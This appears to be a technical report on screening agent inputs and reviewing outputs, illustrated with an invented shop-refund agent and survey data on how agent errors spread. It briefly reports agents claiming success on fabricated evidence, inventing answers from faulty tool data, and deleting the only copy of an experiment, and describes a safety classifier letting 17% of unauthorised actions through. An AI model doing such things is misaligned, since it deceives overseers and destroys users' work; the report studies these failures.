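# Input screening and output review for catching the errors of AI agents

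## Where a check can stand in an agent's run

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result, and chooses again until it has nothing left to do. Its actions change things, so a mistake can delete a file or send a payment to the wrong account, not just produce bad text. Developers look for such mistakes at both ends of a run. Input screening examines the task and the material an agent reads before the agent relies on them. Output review examines the answer, the changed files or records, and the log of the run after the agent has acted. Developers can also check the agent's plan, or each action just before the agent takes it. An earlier check can prevent more harm, but there is less information to base it on.

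### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model then outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to run. If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model outputs a message. A single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls. The full record of a run, with every thought, action and observation in order, is called its trajectory.

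An agent receives input throughout its run, because each tool result is new material for it to read. A web page fetched at step 40 can mislead it as badly as a muddled request at step one. Output also includes more than the agent's closing message. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it changed on the user's machine, so someone who reads only the closing message has reviewed only the agent's account of its work.

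### A refund request, checked at four points

In an invented example, an online shop's agent can look up orders, search the help pages, issue refunds and send email. A customer writes that the headphones from order 4417 arrived broken and asks for the money back. The agent looks up the order and finds a price of $89 and a delivery date 41 days ago. It searches for the refund policy and finds a page that allows 60 days for damaged goods. The shop cut that window to 30 days last month, but nobody deleted the old page. The agent plans to refund the full price to the original card and then email the customer. It calls the refund tool, the payment service moves the money and returns a success code, and the agent sends the email. The shop has paid $89 it did not owe, and nobody has been alerted.

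| Check | What a checker can examine | What is still missing | What the check can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input screening | The customer's message; each record or page as it arrives | What the agent will make of it | Any effect that would follow from the material |
| Plan review | The intended steps and the reasons for them | The exact calls and their results | Every effect of the plan |
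| Action check | The exact call (order 4417, $89, original card) and the run so far | The call's result and all later actions | This one effect |
| Output review | The payment record, the email, the closing message, the trajectory | Sometimes, the knowledge of what should have happened | Nothing already done; only further harm |

A check at any of these points could catch the error from the outdated page, given the right information. A screen that compares the page with the current policy would stop it at once, but without knowing whether the page mattered, since both versions give the same answer for an order that arrived 12 days ago. A plan reviewer who knows the 30-day rule would object to the refund. An action check would block the refund if it compared the delivery date with the current window, but not if it only compared the amount with the price paid, because $89 is the correct price.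 An auditor could find the mistake the following week, but by then the shop would have to ask the customer for money back.

A checker does not always receive all the information that exists at its point in the run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, for the company's coding agent. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and withholds tool results because they might contain hostile text. In the refund run, a classifier built that way would receive the customer's request and the refund call but not the outdated page. It could still block the call for other reasons, but it could not trace the mistake to that page.

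An action check inspects something the agent has produced, so it resembles output review. Anthropic calls its classifier for this check the "output layer" and its scan of tool results for planted instructions the "input layer". In this report, a check is upstream if it comes before an action takes effect and downstream if it comes after, so an action check is upstream, along with input screening and plan review.

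Software that runs agents has to make the same distinction. In Claude Code, a developer can attach a small program, called a hook, to particular moments of a run, and Anthropic's hooks reference lists which hooks can block. A hook on the user's prompt can reject it, and a hook that fires before a tool call can stop the call. A hook that fires after a successful call cannot block it because, in the reference's words, the "tool already ran", but it can pass a message to the model or end the run. Another hook fires after a batch of calls and can halt the loop before the model's next turn. In the shop, neither of these later hooks could recall the refund, but either could keep the email from going out. A check is therefore upstream or downstream only in relation to a particular effect, and the same check can come after the refund but before the email.

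### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers had terms for problems like the shop's well before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes three words that people often use interchangeably. A *failure* is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge the cause to be.

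In the refund run, the fault is the old help page, which lay dormant until someone asked about an order between 30 and 60 days old. The error is the entry in the agent's context that makes order 4417 eligible, and the failure is the payment. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never cause a failure, because the system may never use the bad part of its state or may overwrite it first. When a component does fail, its failure becomes a fault for the next component, which is how errors spread. Studies of agents often use "error" more loosely, for the wrong step itself.

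Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what a system is for rather than by its written specification, because the specification may be wrong. If the shop's managers had mistyped the new policy as 300 days, a check that enforced the written rule would approve refunds the shop didn't want to pay.

### Measuring a check

A check can miss real errors or raise false alarms. Its *recall* is the share of real errors it catches, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of correct items it wrongly flags. Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds, of which 20 are wrong, and an action check flags 16 of the wrong ones and 49 of the 980 correct ones. Its recall is 16/20, or 80%, and its false-positive rate is 49/980, or 5%. Of the 65 flags, 49 are false, so about three in four refunds that a clerk reviews will be correct. When errors are rare, even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm the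 reviewer with false alarms.

Anthropic tested its action classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' work and on 52 recorded agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The full system blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and let through 17% of the unauthorised actions. With only 52 such actions, each one changes the 17% figure by almost two percentage points.

Someone has to know the right answer to produce such numbers or to judge a single refund. Software testers call the source of that knowledge an *oracle*. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the difficulty as telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Without an automated oracle, a human has to decide. The price on the order record is a partial oracle for the refund because it shows the correct amount but not whether the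 customer is eligible. The current policy and the delivery date together would determine eligibility.

Oracles matter most for *silent failures*, wrong effects that raise no error message or other signal. (In the older literature, Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all, and call the kind meant here an "unsignaled failure.") The shop's refund is one example. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes another, in which an online service returns a well-formed reply with the standard success code but the wrong number. In the paper's tests, an unguarded agent gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time. With a second model as judge, which had no independent evidence to check the number against, about 70% of answers were still wrong. It made almost no difference whether the judge could block or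 only advise.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials on four types of tool fault. Three types produce an explicit error, while the fourth corrupts the content of an otherwise normal reply. Whether agents detected a fault depended on whether it produced an error message. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found a similar split in what agents do next. Between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident, invented answer. The figure reached 38% when the tool returned partial data, but when the tool refused outright, agents tended to admit failure. The runs went wrong when the agent first accepted the bad data, before any retry or loss of direction. A harness that runs checks only after an error message will therefore miss bad data that arrives without one.

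### Other ways of dividing the ground

Researchers cut up the run differently. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and sorted them partly by when verification happens. They write an agent's plan as a sequence of actions, π = (a₁, …, aₙ), and a safety rule as a logical formula φ. To verify is to determine whether π satisfies φ, and there are three moments for doing it:

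- *Pre-execution verification* examines the whole plan before any action. It can reject the plan before anything irreversible happens, but it needs a complete plan.
- *Runtime verification* examines each action before it executes, or looks a fixed number of steps ahead. It copes with an agent that makes up its plan as it goes, but cannot judge actions that the agent has not yet generated.
- *Post-hoc verification* examines the finished trace. It serves audits and later learning, and cannot prevent harm during the run.

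These correspond closely to plan review, action checks and output review. The notation also shows why an action check sometimes cannot reach a decision. If φ requires the agent to look up an order before refunding it, the checker can decide at the refund call, because the earlier actions are on record. If φ requires an email after every refund, the checker cannot decide at that point, because the email would come later.

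The scheme begins with the plan, so it has no separate stage for screening what the agent reads. LlamaFirewall, a security system that works on prompts, reasoning and generated code, is classed as runtime. That is reasonable for a survey of plan verification, but it leaves no obvious category for a check on the shop's outdated page. Dantas and colleagues count 15 studies as pre-execution, 8 as runtime and 6 as post-hoc; the other 9 have no defined stage. Most of the pre-execution work needs a finite workflow laid out in advance, which the refund agent does not have. The counts are a rough guide to where researchers have worked, since a repeat search found eleven records that the reviewers judged eligible but that were not among the original 38.

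Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEx*, distinguish only between checks before and after execution. In "pre-facto" validation, a human approves the model's code or action before it runs. In "post-facto" validation, the human judges the outcome afterwards. They argue that post-facto validation is often much easier, because code is notoriously harder to read than a result is to inspect. They also concede that the risk of unintended consequences would rule this approach out in many applications, and propose to limit that risk by undoing actions or confining the damage. Their argument is strongest when the mistake is obvious from the result alone, as when an email reaches the wrong person. To recognise that an $89 refund on a real order was a mistake, the reviewer would also have to look up the policy.

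Product documentation uses different terms again, and they can mislead. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes automatic checks called input guardrails, output guardrails and tool guardrails. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that gives the final output. Suppose the shop splits its agent into a chain of three, with a receptionist agent, a refunds agent and a writer agent that composes the reply. If a developer attaches an input guardrail and an output guardrail to the refunds agent, the only one that can move money, neither will run.

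According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, an input guardrail starts in parallel with the agent by default, to save time, and the model may already have run tools when the guardrail trips. The guardrail can therefore halt the run after a refund has gone out, unless the developer sets it to finish before the agent starts. An output guardrail checks the final answer before it leaves the system, so it can stop a bad email draft but not a payment the agent made three steps earlier. Tool guardrails can run before or after a tool call, but they cover function tools that the developer defines, not OpenAI's hosted tools or the built-in ones for running shell commands, operating a computer and editing files.

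For workflows with many custom tool calls, OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. For sensitive actions, the run can pause for human approval. The harness records the proposed call instead of executing it, saves the state of the run, and resumes once someone has decided. In the documentation's example, a support agent decides to cancel an order, but the order is not canceled until a person, or a policy acting for one, approves.

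## How an error travels through an agent's run

The shop lost $89 because of one page that its agent read once. Many runs last dozens of steps, and in that time a mistake may lead to further mistakes, go unnoticed for twenty steps, get corrected, or make no difference to the result. The benefit of checking early depends on how often errors spread and how often agents fix them unaided.

### The arithmetic of step errors

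Suppose an agent has a 3% chance of getting each step wrong, regardless of earlier steps. The chance of getting 30 steps in a row right is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%, so about 60% of 30-step runs contain at least one error.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model to calculate how long a task can get before an agent's success rate drops to some level s. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, the answer is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a success rate of 50%, an accuracy of 97% per step allows 23 steps, 99% allows 69, and 99.9% allows 693. Raising accuracy from 97% to 99% means removing two errors in three, which a check with a recall of 67% would do if the agent fixed every caught error before moving on.

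Two of the model's assumptions are too simple: that the risk is the same at every step, and that a single error ruins the run. Suppose instead that the risk depends on the previous step, so that the agent still errs on 3% of the steps that follow a right step but on 36% of those that follow a wrong one. The chance of a first error doesn't change, so 60% of runs still contain an error. But the average number of errors per run rises from 0.90 to 1.32. The extra errors all fall in runs that already had one, which raises the average in those runs from 1.5 to 2.2.

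Because errors cluster, the timing of a check matters. A check that catches 80% of errors leaves 0.26 of the 1.32 errors per run if it runs once, at the end. If it runs after every step and the agent immediately fixes what it catches, the risk of an error at the next step falls back to 3%. The agent then makes 0.96 errors per run, of which 0.19 remain. That is 27% fewer than with the check at the end, at the same recall. If errors were independent, either schedule would leave 0.18 per run.

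Clustering also affects anyone who judges an agent from a sample of steps. In the clustered example, 4.4% of all steps are wrong, and 60% of runs contain at least one error. If the same number of errors were scattered at random, 74% of runs would contain at least one. Ten neighbouring steps from one run are weaker evidence about the agent than one step from each of ten runs.

The example still understates the danger, because it lets one correct step bring the risk back down to 3%, whereas an agent can hold a wrong belief until the end of the run.

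### Why one error follows another

Sinha and colleagues tested whether past errors cause new ones. They gave models a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers and asked them, turn after turn, to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Then they edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy fell even in very large models that were almost perfect when the record had no errors, possibly because a model trained to predict likely text continues a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

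Errors also spread when a sound step builds on an earlier mistake, which this experiment's scoring leaves out. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as right if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong. But an agent that has opened the wrong file will make its next ten edits in the wrong place, however well it reasons about each one.

The largest body of evidence on errors in real runs comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The study covers 2,518 runs, of which 1,851 were command-line tasks, 565 were repairs to software repositories, and 102 were bioinformatics tasks. A step counts as an error if it commits the agent to something beyond just reading, is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, and leads the task away from a solution, even if a later step brings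 it back. Two annotators independently looked for the first error in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two reached a Cohen's κ of 0.73 on which step it was, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

In the repository tasks, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong step, a rate more than 13 times as high. In the terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%, a ratio of about 11.

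Those ratios don't isolate the effect of one error on the next. If the risk after a right step were 5.3% in every terminal run, about four in five runs of average length would contain an error. Rahman and colleagues report errors in 829 of the 1,851 runs, or 45%. Differences in run length explain some of the gap, and differences between tasks and between agents probably explain the rest. A hard task makes both a step and the one after it more likely to be wrong, even if neither error causes the other. Errors therefore cluster partly because some runs are more error-prone than others, so checks could be more thorough on hard tasks from the start.

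Rahman and colleagues also had AI judges sort 6,967 mistakes into root faults, which start something new, and cascades, which follow from an earlier mistake. Root faults made up 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands or repeats of a command that had already failed, were 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors were 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. Two judges agreed only moderately on which mistakes were root faults and which were cascades (κ = 0.64), so the exact shares are uncertain. But a harness that looks for rejected commands will mostly find the effects of earlier mistakes, and a developer who starts from a rejected command may have to read back several steps to find the cause.

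### From the decisive error to the first visible sign

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, timed how failures unfold. They collected runs by 21 agents, which combined seven models with three harnesses, on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that automatic tests grade by the final state of the machine. Of 1,794 usable runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people then read each failed run in full and settled on three steps:

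- The *decisive error* is the wrong step that, looking back, determined that the run would fail. It need not be the first error.
- *Lock-in* is the point after which the agent never got back on course.
- The *first visible sign* is the first observable evidence that something has gone wrong, if any appears.

The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12 and the median first sign of the error at about step 16. Half of the failed runs had 27 steps or fewer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also found that errors began early. In its 95 failed runs, the median fault came 18% of the way through the run.

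The median window for recovery, from the decisive error to lock-in, was one step, even though the median decisive error came at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12. The median gap can differ from the gap between the medians, as three invented runs show. Suppose their decisive errors fall at steps 3, 7 and 11, and their lock-ins at steps 20, 8 and 12. The medians are 7 and 12, five steps apart, but the windows are 17, 1 and 1 steps long, so the median window is 1. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 39% of failed runs had no window because the decisive error was also the point of lock-in, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. A check that ran only every ten steps would usually come after lock-in.

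One of their cases shows how a failure can stay hidden. An agent built on GPT-5 had to create a website inside a repository managed with Git, a program that tracks changes to files. At step 2 it ran "cd", the command for moving to another directory, but the directory didn't change and no error message appeared. A successful "cd" prints nothing either, so the agent assumed the command had worked. The annotators put lock-in at step 6. The agent kept writing pages in the wrong directory until step 23, when it tried to stage the site for saving and got an error from Git because it was not in a repository.

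The run might still have been saved after lock-in at step 6. Zhao and colleagues treat lock-in as an empirical matter, since they saw no recovery after that point but didn't prove that none was possible. A reviewer who looked in at step 10 could have told the agent which directory it was in, and the agent could have moved the files. An outside check may therefore still help after the agent has lost its chance to recover on its own, although the AI monitor that Zhao and colleagues tried on unfinished runs seldom raised an alarm before lock-in. A harness that printed the current directory after every "cd" would have exposed the mistake at step 2 with very little effort.

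Zhao and colleagues' annotators marked a decisive error in every failed run. Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake in 588 of their failed runs, about 43%, and describe these failures as building up gradually. The agents are unlikely to explain the difference, because both studies drew on CodeTracer, a public collection of trajectories that supplied 71% of Zhao and colleagues' runs. The labelling rules are a better explanation. Zhao and colleagues judged steps in hindsight, while Rahman and colleagues asked whether a step was wrong given what the agent knew at the time.

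The two rules would give different results for the refund run. In hindsight, the decisive error is the step where the agent accepted the 60-day window. But that step and every later one were reasonable given the evidence the agent had, so a checker with the same information would find nothing to object to at any step, however early it looked.

### What goes wrong at the decisive step

Zhao and colleagues also assigned a cause to each decisive error. The last column of the table, inferred from their definitions, lists where a checker would have to look for evidence of each kind of cause.

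| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs | Where the evidence against it lies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts on an unverified assumption | 30.7% | In the environment, for anyone who looks |
| It ignores or forgets a stated requirement | 14.9% | In the task description |
| It misreads output or carries on despite contrary evidence | 8.5% | In tool results already on record |
| It acts before doing basic verification | 3.7% | In the environment |
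| It lacks knowledge of the subject, tool or interface | 24.0% | Outside the run, in documentation or with an expert |
| It picks a reasonable strategy but executes it wrongly | 8.8% | In the action and its result |
| Something external blocks it, or another cause | 9.4% | Usually in error messages |

In the first four rows, which make up about 58% of the failures, the agent already had the information it needed or could have got it. Zhao and colleagues call these errors epistemic. They were the largest group for each of the 21 agents, accounting for between 44% and 80% of its failures.

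A Gemini agent that had to create a shared directory put "sudo", which runs a command with administrator rights, in front of its first command. The system returned an error because it could not find a program called sudo. The agent wrongly concluded that it lacked permission, and ended up building the directory under its home folder, where nobody had asked for it. Its second command had probably already created the right directory. That command did this without sudo before calling sudo for something else, and the shell runs the second part only if the first succeeds.

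A filter on the agent's commands would probably not have blocked any of this, because creating a directory is harmless and the evidence of the error was in the file system. The other errors in the first row of the table are similar, since a checker can catch a false assumption only by inspecting the environment or making the agent do so. A forgotten requirement is easier to catch in principle, because the checker can compare the agent's work with the task description from the first step.

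### How often agents recover

Errors are common in successful runs too. Zhao and colleagues found that the agent had recovered from at least one error in 71% of the 610 successful runs. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts took 12. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but the agent acted on at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

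Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if it contains a first mistake and still solves the task. That happened in 343 runs, or 30.5% of those with a first mistake. Zhao and colleagues' figures imply a similar share of 27%, based on about 433 successful runs with an error and 1,184 failed runs. Because the two studies share a source of trajectories, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent.

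In 38.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent never acknowledged going wrong, according to an AI judge that read its reasoning after the mistake. When an agent did notice, an error message had usually prompted it. When nothing was visibly broken, the agent caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to whether agents recovered from it. In the repository tasks, agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed the mistake. In the terminal tasks, they recovered in 18% of the runs where they noticed and 16% of those where they didn't. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of task to feedback. A repository comes with tests, and a failing test exposes a mistake even if the agent's reasoning missed it. This explanation is plausible, although the two kinds of task also differ in other ways. If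 it is right, a check that only alerts an agent to a mistake will help less than one that also lets the agent find out when it has fixed it.

Recovery looks more common when each error is counted separately. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, annotated 1,403 errors by agents that browsed the web and used desktop applications, and found that the agents resolved 725 of them, or 52%, without help. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed at the next step and was back on the airline's site three steps later. An error counts as resolved even if the run later fails for another reason, so the 52% is compatible with the 30.5%. In 172 of the 725 cases, the annotators saw no point at which the agent recognised its error, and the problem went away as the agent carried on with the task.

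Duan and colleagues conclude that outside help should go first to errors the agent is unlikely to fix. If an action check stopped the run at every error, about half of its interruptions would be for errors the agent would have fixed on its own. But waiting for the agent to fix an error only makes sense when the error can do no lasting damage in the meantime, which is true of a search term typed in the wrong box but not of a mistaken refund.

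Agents that fail to recover from an error usually keep running. In Zhao and colleagues' study, only 18% of failed runs ended soon after lock-in. Repairing the wrong problem wasted the most steps. It dominated the rest of the run in 24% of failures and accounted for 39% of all steps wasted after lock-in. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success on fabricated evidence, and 84% of that fabrication began at or after lock-in. Rahman and colleagues found that the last step looked correct on its own in about 84% of failed coding and terminal runs, so an output review that starts at the end of the log will often start at a step with no error in it.

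The agents in Zhao and colleagues' study ran on models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and passed between 19% and 45% of the tasks. Most of Rahman and colleagues' trajectories come from models of the same period, but they report that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 solves 81.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a single attempt. Newer agents fail less often, and the mix of causes among their remaining failures may be different.

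### Errors that never reach the result

Some errors fade without anyone deliberately correcting them. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire along chains of two or three models, each of which rewrote what it received. The next model in the chain corrected or weakened 54.6% of the false claims they tracked and amplified 7.3%. Rewriting also removed or overcorrected some true statements. Deletions and overcorrections made up another 15.2% of the tracked claims, and in the three-model chains factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. These chains produced only text, so a false claim could not lead to a payment or an overwritten file.

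Software testers have a more exact account of how errors disappear. Voas (1990), in *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis*, sets out three conditions that must all hold for a program to fail:

1. The program executes the faulty code.
2. The fault makes the program's internal state wrong, which Voas calls infection.
3. The wrong state changes the output, which Voas calls propagation.

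If any of these rarely happens, the fault can go unnoticed. For example, a line of code should compute the remainder after division by 10,000,000, but the programmer types some other large number. If the values are nearly always positive and below 100, the remainder usually comes out right anyway, with no infection. Similarly, if a program computes x wrongly and then prints x times y, the output is still almost always correct when y is almost always zero.

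The failure rate is the product of three probabilities:

failure rate = P(execution) × P(infection, given execution) × P(propagation, given infection)

The formula holds for one fault at a time. Several faults can interact, and Voas notes that removing one can even raise the failure rate, for example when two faults had been cancelling each other out. *PIE* (Voas, 1992) presents the approach as a way to estimate the three probabilities statistically by running the program. The dissertation's method needs no oracle. It deliberately alters code or data and counts how often the change propagates, which measures how easily a fault could remain hidden.

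The shop's outdated help page fits the scheme. Suppose the agent reads the page in 40% of refund requests, and in 10% of those the order is between 30 and 60 days old, so the page makes the agent wrongly believe the customer is eligible. Suppose also that 75% of those cases end in a payment, because in the rest the agent finds another reason to refuse. The failure rate is 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.03, or 3%. Out of 1,000 requests, the agent reads the old page in 400, forms a wrong belief in 40 and makes a wrong payment in 30.

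An input screen that compares the page with the current policy could raise an alarm in any of the 400 cases, and would almost certainly do so within the first 20 requests. An auditor who examines 20 finished requests at random has only a 46% chance of finding at least one wrong refund. The screen is therefore much better than the audit at detecting the faulty page, but much worse at identifying wrong refunds. The page led to no wrong payment in 370 of the 400 cases, so the shop would still have to check the payment records to learn which customers it had overpaid.

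For an agent, the third factor also depends on what counts as output. A benchmark's tests check little beyond the files that the task asked for. Rahman and colleagues found between 3 and 14 runs, depending on the AI judge, in which the agent solved the task but took an irreversible, destructive action along the way. In one, the agent needed disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, which did not affect the graded result.

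A fault that has been harmless so far can also become harmful. If customers start returning items later after the holidays, and the share of orders between 30 and 60 days old rises from 10% to 30%, the shop's wrong refunds triple to 90 in 1,000, even though neither the page nor the agent has changed.

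## Screening the task and the material an agent reads

The agent went wrong because the shop's help page was out of date. An agent can also go wrong because its task leaves out something important, or because somebody planted text in a document to take control of the run. These problems need different screens. Only someone who knows what the user wants can fill a gap in a task, and a screen can detect an outdated page only by comparing it with a more current record. Planted text may be recognizable by its wording. A screen that finds a problem can trigger a question, block the material, remove part of it, or pass it on with a warning.

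### Unclear tasks

A screen for unclear tasks receives the user's request and sometimes the files or records the request refers to. It must decide whether a missing detail would change the result and, if so, ask the user about it. In most experiments, the screen is the agent's own model, instructed to ask before starting work.

Many gaps in a task's instructions don't matter. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted details from complete tasks to create 285 incomplete ones. The missing detail could be the goal, a constraint, an input such as the data source, or background knowledge. They then ran agents on the incomplete tasks and classified each gap as outcome-critical if it made agents fail, divergent if it led them to different end states, or benign if they coped without the detail.

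If a customer asks the shop for a refund on "the headphones" without giving an order number, the omission is harmless if they have bought only one pair, but if they have bought two, the agent may refund the wrong one. The message is identical in both cases, so a screen needs the order history to determine whether to ask which pair the customer means.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured how much asking helps coding agents. They took 500 real software issues from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark that grades repairs with automatic tests, and had GPT-4o reduce each issue to a vague summary. Agents worked under three conditions:

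- *Full*: the agent received the original issue and could not ask questions.
- *Hidden*: it received only the summary and could not ask questions.
- *Interaction*: it received the summary and had to question a simulated user, a second model that held the original issue.

All six models solved more issues when they could ask questions than when they couldn't, but fewer than with the original text. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate in the Full condition, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Asking questions lengthened Claude Sonnet 4's average run from 65 steps to 75.

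The experiment probably overstates the benefit of asking in ordinary use. Its summaries left out more code snippets and error messages than real vague issues do, so the agents had more to recover. The simulated user also knew which files needed changes, while agents in the Full condition had to work that out themselves.

An agent must also notice when it needs to ask. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either the full issue or the summary and made questions optional. When told that questions were critical to success, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 18% of the summaries and asked needlessly on 3% of the full issues. With a neutral prompt, it failed to ask on 44% of the summaries. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate encouragement cut failures to ask from 81% to 9% but raised needless questions from zero to 24%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt, while Llama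 3.1 asked about nearly everything when strongly encouraged.

Later work tries to make agents more selective about asking questions. *CLEAT* (2026) trains an agent to judge when a question is worthwhile. The trained agent asked questions on 85.6% of the vague instructions in the IN3 test set, and it correctly chose whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and complete. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, wrote several programs from the same request and asked about the points where they behaved differently, but many of its questions were unnecessary. *CONTRA* (2026) keeps only questions whose answers would change how the finished program behaves, and it uses each answer to choose the next question or to stop. It had the best balance of needed and needless questions with all four agents tested, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

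Agents are better at working out what the user wants than at working out implementation details. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared agents' runs with a verified list of facts they should have established before writing code. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode covered intent and scope most reliably, but Codex covered only 42.0% of the points about code structure and 41.9% of those about the meaning of the data. In the shop, the equivalent mistake would be knowing that a customer wants a refund but not whether the "delivery date" field records dispatch or arrival.

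### When an answer still helps

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly a clarification loses its value during a run. They took 84 of the incomplete LHAW tasks and inserted the missing information at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions an agent needed when given the complete task, whether or not the agent had asked for it. The study covers four models and more than 6,000 runs.

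On MCP-Atlas, a set of short tool-use tasks, supplying a missing goal helped most when it came early. When the agent received the goal 10% of the way through, at least one of three attempts succeeded in 78% of cases, compared with 80% when the task was complete from the start and 40% when the goal was never supplied. Success fell to 50% when the goal came 30% of the way through, and by 70% supplying it made no difference. Delays in supplying a missing data source reduced success less at first, but by 70% supplying it no longer helped either.

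Gulati and colleagues' results on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of code repairs, contradict the abstract's stronger claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Supplying the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%. The late answer may have helped because code is fairly easy to rewrite. Each of these comparisons rests on about 20 model-task pairs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

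Agents that decide for themselves when to ask clarifying questions tend to ask late or not at all. In 300 sessions on simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Asking in more sessions didn't mean better work, since Claude completed 11% of its sessions successfully and GPT-5.2 only 3%. A harness can address the timing by requiring a round of clarification before the agent can change anything.

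### Task contracts

The answers are more useful written down in a task contract, which states what the agent should deliver, which inputs it may rely on, what it must not do and how someone will judge the result. The agent can see from an empty field what it still needs to ask, and later checks can compare its actions with the finished contract. For the refund, the contract might name order 4417, cap the payment at $89, require the original card and cite the current returns policy by date. Checking the help page against that date would have shown that it was old.

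OpenAI recommends a contract of this kind for authorised security testing, where an agent probes computer systems for weaknesses. Before each sensitive call, a checker compares the target, action, caller's identity and time with a written scope. It refuses anything outside the scope and pauses for human review if the case is ambiguous.

*SWE-Clar* (2026) separates drafting requirements from building the software. A coding agent first questions a simulated client, and its instructions require it to establish how the user will start the software and what inputs and outputs to expect. Once the agent ends this phase, it must build the software without further guidance.

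The agent in *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) asks up to ten questions and writes a specification in ordinary language, which a second model translates into Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. This doesn't always help, and one configuration with Claude Sonnet 5 did worse on first attempts when the agent could ask up to ten questions. Each rewrite of the user's wishes can introduce a mistake like the mistyped 300-day refund policy.

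### Wrong and stale data

A data screen uses rules that a developer wrote in advance to check records, replies from online services and notes the agent saved earlier. Researchers have measured these screens in agents much less than filters for planted text, but the checks are ordinary software practice.

A *schema check* tests whether a record has the right fields and whether each value is of a permitted type and within a permitted range. Simple code can reject a price of −89 or a delivery date of "soon". The harness can then fetch the record again or stop the run. If it passes on only the valid fields, it should flag what is missing, because agents are especially prone to invent answers from partial data.

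*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) extends schema checks to messages in ordinary language. A language model converts each message from an outside agent into a fixed format. Ordinary code then verifies that every value has an allowed type and comes from a closed vocabulary, and replaces free text with meaningless identifiers. This also removes most opportunities to plant instructions in a message, but the agent loses any information the format has no field for.

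A well-formed reply with a wrong price will pass any schema check. The screen can catch the error only if it has another figure to compare the price with, such as the amount the customer's bank paid.

A *freshness check* compares the age of a piece of data with a limit. Suppose a record changes at random, once every 50 days on average, and the agent works from a copy that the harness renews every 5 days. With λ as the rate of change and T as the time between renewals, the share of reads that return an outdated copy is

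1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

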